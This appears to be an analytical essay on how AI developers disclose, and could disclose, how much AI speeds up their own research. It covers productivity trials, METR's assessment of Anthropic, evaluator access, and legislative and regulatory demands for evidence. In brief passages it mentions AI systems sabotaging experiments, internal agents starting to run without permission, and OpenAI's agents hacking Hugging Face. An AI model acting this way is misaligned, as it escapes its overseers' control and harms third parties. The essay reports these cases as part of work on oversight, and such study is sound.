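In late 2025, an Anthropic system card put the median estimated productivity gain among heavy users of its model at twofold and the mean at more than threefold. One reader in wunan's LessWrong thread about these numbers didn't believe them, because METR had shown that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

That reader was thinking of METR's 2025 randomised trial. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%, but tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

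The trial is a good reason to distrust self-reports, but it doesn't justify ignoring them. The programmers believed that a ten-hour task had taken them eight hours with AI when it had taken 11.9, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. If they overestimated by the same factor, the true figure was about 2.7. Anthropic's staff may well be more biased than open-source programmers, since their employer makes the tool, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of four for the gain to disappear. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower than four.

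The trial's main result is also out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, describes a follow-up in which newer models seemed to speed programmers up. But METR no longer considers the trial design reliable, because some programmers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, when they expected AI to save them a lot of time. Many also run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task takes.

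A small example shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't help with the others, saving 25% of the total time. If the programmer keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the remaining six take five and a half hours instead of six, and the study finds a saving of only 8%. Staff surveys probably overstate the gain, while trials of this kind now understate it.

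### From productivity to progress

Anthropic published its estimate of a fourfold productivity gain together with an interpretation that made it sound much less important. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recounts that Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress in this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold.

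Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagreed strongly. It guesses that progress would double once AI made researchers about five times as fast, and says a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project implies a figure of around eight times. Kwa's formula gives a similar answer. Cotra's upper estimate is that doubling progress would require algorithms to improve three times as fast, which under the formula takes 3^(1/0.55), or about 7.4, times as much labour. All these figures suggest that Anthropic's estimate is far too high.

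By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting a twelvefold gain, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast. Under Anthropic's conversion, a doubling would have required a gain much larger than twelvefold. Hiring and other causes explain part of the doubling. The staff may also have overestimated their gain, but that would make the conversion look even worse, because the doubling would then have taken even less help from AI. A reader who trusted both of the numbers Anthropic published in the spring would probably have overestimated productivity and still expected too little progress.

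### What is cheap to reveal

| Published figure | What it measures | What a rival could learn | What it shows about research speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude writes over 90% of merged code | Who wrote the code | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Eight times as much code per engineer | Volume of code | That coding agents are worth using widely | Too high even for coding, which is only part of research |
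| 5.7 agent-workdays per human workday | Running time | How much computing power to give researchers | Depends on what the agents achieve |
| AI leads 26% of research work | How independently AI works | That AI can already handle many whole tasks | Shows the direction, not the pace |
| Staff feel 4 or 12 times as productive | Personal productivity | Very little | Overall speedup is much smaller |
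| Speedup of 1.5 or more, or about 1.7, in system cards | Pace of improvement | That large gains are still possible | A direct estimate |

Most of these figures would help a competitor very little, and most provide little information about research speedup. OpenAI acknowledges that it limits what it shares, and promises more transparency "while balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information."

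But a company may also publish weak measures because it has no better ones. OpenAI says that code is easy to count but hard to relate to research progress. Measures closer to progress, such as how often agents succeed, take more work to develop and check, so even a company with nothing to hide might start with code counts.

The system-card estimates show that developers do publish some useful information. Developers lose little by revealing a single ratio, and it is a direct answer to the question about pace. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's November post, also lists an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index among its measures of output. Most of what developers withhold is the evidence that would explain or confirm such estimates, as Anthropic's redactions showed.

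Readers also can't easily compare companies. Pistillo and colleagues point out that each company reports voluntarily, irregularly and with its own measures. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Epoch AI's list of research tasks, but Anthropic reports how far it has automated the work, while OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed. Many of the simpler figures will soon stop being informative. For example, Claude's share of the code can't rise much above 90%, however much faster research becomes.

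### Telling investors

Anthropic has also discussed its pace with investors. On 2 November 2026, it amended its S-1, the description of business and risks that a company files before first selling shares to the public in the United States, to say that it might soon meet its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic amended the filing again to say that it had met the threshold.

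The threshold counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so the filing is not a second measurement that confirms METR's.

Still, the claim is more than marketing, because investors can sue over a materially false statement in an S-1, and the law that protects many corporate forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. Rapid progress may attract investors, but publicly stating that AI is dramatically accelerating its own development also invites regulation. Competitors learn that Anthropic expects a large gain from its next models, but not how it plans to achieve one.

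### Leaks and boasting

In the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues, 20 researchers had a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention. The paper's abstract reports a larger number, 17 of 25, for the looser claim that companies would *increasingly* reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Both counts are approximate because Claude helped sort the answers into categories.

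So far, the participants who expected secrecy and those who expected leaks and boasting have both been partly right. Anthropic uses its newest models internally for about two months before selling anything as good, and it blocks some research uses of the version it sells. But it also says publicly how much those models help. Boasting reveals that research has become faster without necessarily revealing the method. It may even make secrecy easier, because a company can impress investors without showing them its methods.

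### Were people told?

METR's finding surprised many people who follow AI closely, including some at METR. Cotra, who works there but took no part in the assessment, called it the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already much better at AI research than Davidson had realised, and was improving faster. Since well-informed readers were this surprised, the public evidence had presumably been too weak.

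Benjamin Todd's scoring of 18 months of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), seems to support this view. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. One would expect this order if the people closest to the secrets knew the most.

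But several of the worst misses concerned things anyone could follow. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and Todd counted $100 billion by July. In the spring, Todd had already shown that frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Secrecy doesn't fully explain why forecasters missed that trend. Some made their predictions before the later figures existed, but people also tend to expect rapid growth to slow.

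Mowshowitz argues that the companies had said openly how fast things were going and people hadn't believed them. The dates support this. OpenAI published its figures on 6 September, and Fortune covered them two days later. Anthropic published its automation figures on 18 September and its estimate of a speedup of at least 1.5 at about the same time. Mowshowitz also quotes a calculation by Todd that extrapolates Anthropic's automation figures. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

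Such an extrapolation is fragile because it assumes that AI will take over the hardest tasks as quickly as it did the first quarter. It also predicts how much work AI will do, not how much faster models will improve. That difference mattered to Davidson, who had been unsure whether extra research labour would help much if computing power didn't grow faster too. Counting agents or lines of code could not have answered that question. A doubling in the pace of improvement, mostly due to AI, ruled out the strongest version of the worry, though Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later.

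Outsiders had plenty of evidence about how much AI was doing, but much less about what difference it made. Anthropic's speedup estimates addressed the second question, but readers couldn't check them. The company had also said in the spring that a doubling would take a fortyfold gain in productivity.

### How to tell disbelief from missing evidence

The best evidence would be forecasts recorded between late September and 5 November, which would show whether people who had read the system cards expected a speedup near 1.5 or 2, or still expected 1.2. It would also help to know what those people thought Anthropic had claimed. Someone who had never seen Anthropic's estimate wasn't paying enough attention. Someone who had seen it and still believed 1.2 didn't trust it, and someone who accepted 1.5 or 1.7 but was then surprised by 2 was missing information.

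Researchers could also run an experiment before the next such assessment by giving three groups of forecasters a developer's own figures. The first group would get nothing else, the second would also get an independent evaluator's confirmation of the figures, and the third would instead get the scores of the developer's unreleased models. If the confirmation changed estimates most, the main problem would be trust, and if the unreleased models' scores did, it would be secrecy. The forecasters would have to be people who hadn't already heard the answer, and they may be hard to find if the company is famous.

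The available figures suggest that both problems matter. If a careful outsider's typical estimate was 1.2, which is within the range Ryan Greenblatt had expected, it was 0.8 below METR's central estimate of about 2. Anthropic's highest published figure was about 1.7, so readers could have closed 0.5 of that gap by believing Anthropic, while the other 0.3 depended on information it hadn't published. With Anthropic's other published figure, 1.5, those shares would be 0.3 and 0.5. The split is rough because these estimates may not all measure exactly the same thing.

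On this evidence, underestimating the speedup was more common than overestimating it, at least among people who read the figures carefully. A casual reader could take the numbers about code and agents to mean that research had become five or ten times as fast, but experts knew the speedup was smaller than that and discounted the numbers, sometimes too heavily. Secrecy probably contributed to this, because readers had little way of checking which of a company's claims were exaggerated and so had good reason to doubt the accurate ones too.

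## Revealing the pace without revealing the method

Developers could make their claims about speed easier to check by publishing more of the evidence, but competitors would see it too. To protect its methods, a developer can instead publish totals that don't reveal them, or show the evidence privately to an evaluator, a regulator or a committee of legislators.

| Arrangement | Who learns what | What a rival could reconstruct | Who decides on redactions | Who can check |
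|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | Everyone sees a few figures | Perhaps spending and priorities, but not methods | The developer | Nobody outside |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator sees internal data, and the public reads the conclusions | Only what the public report contains | Usually the developer | The evaluator |
| Confidential report to a regulator | Officials see a summary | Nothing, unless it leaks | The developer, which writes the summary | Officials, if they may ask for more |
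| Confidential copy to a legislature | Some members and their staff see the evidence | Nothing, unless it leaks | The committee, once it has the document | Members and their advisers |

### Totals that describe no method

In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and what follows from it. They also considered how much a company might lose by disclosing each one. Nine of the metrics bear on the pace of research or its causes:

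| Metric | What it could show | Sensitivity, according to Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | What AI could do | Low |
| People, AI and mixed teams compared on the same tasks | What people still add | Low to moderate |
| Computation needed to reach a fixed score | How fast methods improve | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | How much faster staff feel | Low |
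| AI's part in major decisions | How far the company relies on AI's judgement | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work AI has taken over | Low to moderate |
| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Whether hiring explains a speedup | Moderate to high |
| How the company divides its computation | A shift towards AI agents doing research | Suited to confidential reports to governments |
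| Computation's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing people | Suited to confidential reports to governments |

The other five mostly concern oversight, such as how often an AI system tries to sabotage an experiment and whether anyone notices.

The computation needed to reach a fixed score comes closest to measuring the pace. Chan and colleagues expect leading companies to volunteer this figure, because publishing it would advertise their skill. But Anthropic removed estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's November assessment. Those estimates may have been more detailed than a single yearly total, or Anthropic may consider even a yearly total more sensitive than Chan and colleagues do.

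An efficiency figure doesn't show what caused the gain, but a few more totals would help. Take again the exponents that Kwa used, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment computation. Suppose a developer reports that, compared with a year ago, it has 1.5 times as many researchers and twice as much computation for experiments, and that its algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. The extra people and chips would account for a factor of

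1.5^0.55 × 2^0.45 ≈ 1.7

Something else must account for the remaining factor of about 1.46. If AI assistance explains it, each researcher now gets about twice as much done, because 2^0.55 is about 1.46.

The exponents are guesses, and the remainder would include good luck as well as AI. Still, these three ratios would let outsiders examine AI's share of the speedup, the part of METR's findings they can now check least. A rival would learn how quickly the developer was hiring and expanding its experiments, which is useful to know but doesn't reveal the developer's methods.

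Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments collect confidential figures and publish only industry-wide aggregates. Because there are so few frontier developers, rivals can learn more from these aggregates than the public can. If only two companies report, each can work out the other's figure from the average. If four report speedups of 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.2, the average is 1.6, and the public can't see that one company has more than doubled its pace. A government could also publish the highest figure, though competitors would probably guess whose it was.

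### What to disclose about internal models

Charnock and colleagues made a similar list for models that developers use for sensitive internal work, such as research or producing training data. To show the pace of progress, a developer could publish its internal models' scores on a few public tests of programming and research, and the share of its internal computation that goes to running those models. They propose that developers report at least every 90 days, and sooner after a significant change.

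Figures on computation could spur competitors to automate faster, so the figures would go only to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements. A developer could tell auditors immediately how an internal model is related to its public ones, and tell everyone else after a short delay.

For companies unwilling to answer the whole list, Charnock and colleagues picked out four questions that they think combine large benefits with little burden or risk:

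- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how
- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it would respond
- what safety measures it applies to internal models

Only the question about abilities directly concerns pace. The answer about human review would give some idea of how far the company has automated its research. A developer could answer all four questions in full without revealing its research speedup. Outsiders might not be able to work out the speedup from the answers, because the proposed answer about abilities is a broad description.

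They would also have to take the answers on trust. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can't easily verify such reports without access to the models, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. That argument is less reassuring for claims about pace, where a company can mislead people with a true statement.

### A rounded figure and the curves behind it

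Suppose a developer's models used to gain 15 points a year on a capability index and now gain 29, a speedup of 1.93 times. The developer rounds this to the nearest half and publishes "2", so readers know the true figure lies between 1.75 and 2.25.

Suppose also that much of the gain came from a new pretraining recipe, which the developer compared with the old one at three scales. The units of computation are arbitrary:

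| Size of training run | Computation with the old recipe | Computation for the same result with the new recipe | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25-fold |
| Medium | 100 | 50 | 2-fold |
| Large | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4-fold |

A rival that saw these results would learn that the gain came from pretraining and grew with scale. It may have tried the same idea in a small run and dropped it after finding a saving of 1.25. It would then have a reason to repeat its discarded experiments at a larger scale. The gains from real methods can also grow with scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as an older network design at 10¹⁵ operations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

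The full training curves would reveal more. If the loss under the new recipe followed the old curve for the first 70% of a run and then fell sharply, the developer must have changed something late in training, perhaps the data or the learning rate. The rival would still have to find the change, but it would know to look late in training.

A rival gets none of these clues from the number 2, since more chips, new staff or better reinforcement learning could all have produced it. A sceptic can't learn much from it for the same reason. An evaluator who has seen the curves can help by confirming the number and saying which explanations the data rule out. METR did this in November when it reported that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration at Anthropic.

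A rounding rule agreed in advance would also leave companies less freedom in how they word a result. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have reported a factor of 2 in August instead of "not yet by a factor of 2", because the private estimate that Brinsa describes rounds to 2. That would hardly have helped a competitor.

Developers could also publish the curves after a delay. If rivals catch up with most big ideas within a year, they would probably gain little from curves that are two years old. The delay would make the evidence useless for urgent decisions, but other researchers could still check whether an evaluator had interpreted it well. Evaluators who expected that check would have another reason to be careful.

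### The terms on which METR works

METR's agreements with companies varied a great deal in 2026. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

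| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR could do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Redact its own non-public information, or leave the project silently | Publish the report without the companies' approval |
| Summary on Mythos 5.1, September | Edit the text | Approve or reject the final wording |
| Review on misalignment, October | Redact any part, or veto publication | Report whether Anthropic had redacted anything |
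| Assessment of research speedup, November | Redact any non-public information | Disclose that it had done so, and whether the findings depended on what was missing |

The Frontier Risk Report was METR's pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without permission, but METR also received private information about the pace of progress. METR disclosed that a company could have withdrawn at any point before it approved the use of its information, and readers wouldn't have known. It also disclosed that it mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and that companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

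METR also wanted to stay on good terms with the companies, so it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know which developer is speeding up fastest.

Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes the process from inside METR. The evaluators couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. They had to send a list of questions, each obviously connected to the risk of misaligned AI. Lawyers and communications staff checked the answers. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss them, and colleagues who later saw the material raised a range of new considerations.

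A questionnaire works best when the evaluator already knows what to look for. If a company has sped up its research in a way that nobody outside has thought of, no question will cover it. An evaluator who works in the company's offices and uses its tools has a better chance of noticing it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic began to offer that kind of access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which would publish its results. Six METR employees received equipment and desks from Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) adds that they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis,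 but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it might help malicious people and some, such as information about computation and training, was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it did and to share their evidence and reasoning with the public. In November, however, most of what Anthropic removed was evidence.

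Giving evaluators this much access creates a new way for information to leak. An evaluator who has worked inside two developers could unintentionally carry ideas from one to the other, or take a job with one of them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a small group within METR may see. These rules make leaks less likely, but they also prevent colleagues from checking each other's work. Cotra's account of the Frontier Risk Report shows how serious that drawback can be.

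### Should the evidence itself be public?

In a later essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra accepts that readers must trust an evaluator not to lie, but thinks they should be able to read a report and reach their own conclusions on hard scientific questions, without having to trust the evaluator's judgement.

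Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could copy each other's safety practices, which they find legally and socially difficult to discuss in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than the companies' employees do, could help set standards. Everyone could see which evaluators were competent, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

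Cotra's example is METR's report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR described its methods but didn't publish its prompts or code. Even so, Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as the evaluators can.

Being this open about research speedup is harder. An incident report can usually describe what an agent did without revealing how its developer trained it, but the best evidence that training has become more efficient may come from the training runs themselves. Cotra counts it as a benefit that openness lets companies learn from each other. That makes everyone safer when competitors copy a safety measure, but copying a faster training method speeds up the whole industry. Someone worried about the pace of AI might therefore want Anthropic to redact the method, even if they doubt that its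 motive was safety.

Cotra's argument about judging the evaluators does apply to pace. METR's estimates from Anthropic's index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's assumptions, so readers have good reason to want to see how it chose those assumptions. If Anthropic won't release the data, it could give them to a second team that hadn't seen METR's answer and publish both conclusions. The result would be more convincing if the teams agreed, and a disagreement would show how much it depends on judgement. A few more people would know Anthropic's secrets, but its competitors would learn hardly anything new.

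In the July essay, Cotra discusses a far more radical proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under an agreement between the United States and China, anyone could see almost everything that an AI researcher at a frontier company can see, including training code and the results of experiments. Only model weights, customer data and a few other things would stay secret. Nobody could hide a research speedup for long or keep a lead by hiding a method. Cotra likes the idea but calls it "a very tall order", since governments would have to force powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system based on outside evaluators.

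### Gyges's objection

Dario Amodei promised in September to give evaluators such as METR employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because a bank supervisor works for the government and has legal authority, while METR is there by invitation and Anthropic can end its access.

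Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that the free tokens METR accepts from the companies are worth a lot of money, and traces part of its funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the money to reach METR, but thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the job. Gyges also considers METR, with about 35 employees, far too small to keep track of a company with thousands.

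Anthropic's October announcement came a month later and didn't mention Gyges, but it answers some of these points. Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. METR had never claimed the role that Gyges says it can't perform. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it hadn't meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability", and that its priority was to develop evaluation methods that governments and others could use.

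The objection about staff numbers matters least for measuring pace. Checking every day whether thousands of employees follow safety rules would take many people, but METR estimated Anthropic's research speedup with the equivalent of two and a half people. The doubts about independence are harder to dismiss, although METR's published work doesn't read as an attempt to please Anthropic. METR criticised Anthropic's public wording and thought the company's models might already have crossed a warning threshold that Anthropic said they hadn't.

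Gyges is most clearly right about authority. When Anthropic dropped the planned check of how it divides its computation, METR could only tell the public, whereas a bank can't cancel part of an inspection. Access also isn't enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, in a TechCrunch report cited by EconoTimes. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet repeat METR's most important measurements.

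### A parliamentary committee asks to see the report

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. On 4 December, Anthropic refused to provide either the full report or the omitted passages, saying the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

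Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter with the same title. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this didn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. The refusal also strengthened a concern that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

White's stated reason doesn't quite support the refusal. A committee of MPs doesn't train AI models, so it could speed up Anthropic's competitors only if it published the report or let it leak. Anthropic had already shared the same information with METR's evaluators, so it doesn't object to every outsider seeing it.

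Anthropic also has a particular reason to help legislators understand its pace. White's letter mentions Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Legislators can't set a sensible limit if they don't know how fast companies are already going or how to measure that speed. METR's president, Chris Painter, made a broader version of this argument to a US Senate subcommittee in September, calling it critical that policymakers have reliable facts about what people have observed from AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

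There are also good arguments on Anthropic's side. Commons committees can take evidence in confidence, but a company can't easily stop them from publishing it later. In 2018 another Commons committee made a visiting American businessman hand over internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, then published many of them. Anthropic may also expect other legislatures to ask for the same thing, and each extra copy makes a leak more likely. It also isn't obvious that MPs would learn more from redacted training data than METR did.

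These arguments support strict conditions better than a complete refusal. Anthropic could let a few members read the report in a guarded room without making copies. The British government did this in 2016 for MPs who wanted to see negotiating texts for a planned EU-US trade agreement. Anthropic could also show the evidence to specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with the company, and let them tell the committee whether METR's conclusions follow. The committee would then have an opinion from people whose jobs don't depend on Anthropic's goodwill, and no training data would have to enter Parliament.

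### What the law requires

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. State officials may pass them to the legislature, but must first weigh the risk to trade secrets.

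Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. As under METR's November terms, the company chooses the redactions but must disclose that it made them. An investigator could later compare the original with the published version.

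None of this requires a developer to report its research speedup. The law defines catastrophic risk by events such as an attack or a loss of control that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A company that doubled its pace of research without expecting any such event could leave the speedup out of the summary, as long as its risk assessment didn't discuss it.

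New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely. Charnock and colleagues note that it also requires confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. The act lets developers keep trade secrets out of what they publish.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models before putting it on the European market. The report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including for developing other models. The AI Office could learn that a model had helped to build its successor, though the code doesn't require companies to say how much this sped up the work. Where signatories publish a summary, they may leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect any trade secrets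 it receives, but it also allows the Commission to request more information and to evaluate a model itself, powers that METR doesn't have.

All three sets of rules give officials more information than the public, so a developer can comply fully and still keep its methods from competitors. None of them requires developers to report the pace of their research. A regulator could add this requirement without asking for any new kind of secret, for instance by requiring that the confidential summaries California already collects include a speedup figure, rounded to the nearest half, with a stated baseline.

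Three major proposals were pending in Washington at the start of December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but the company might already have been using the model for research for months.

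The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would do the most to reveal the pace. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would answer Gyges's objection that METR has no authority. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Officials would need an agreed measure of pace, a baseline and access to internal models to enforce such a limit, and developers now control all three. Most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, during which a developer that kept improving at twice its old pace would make as much progress as it used to make in three years.
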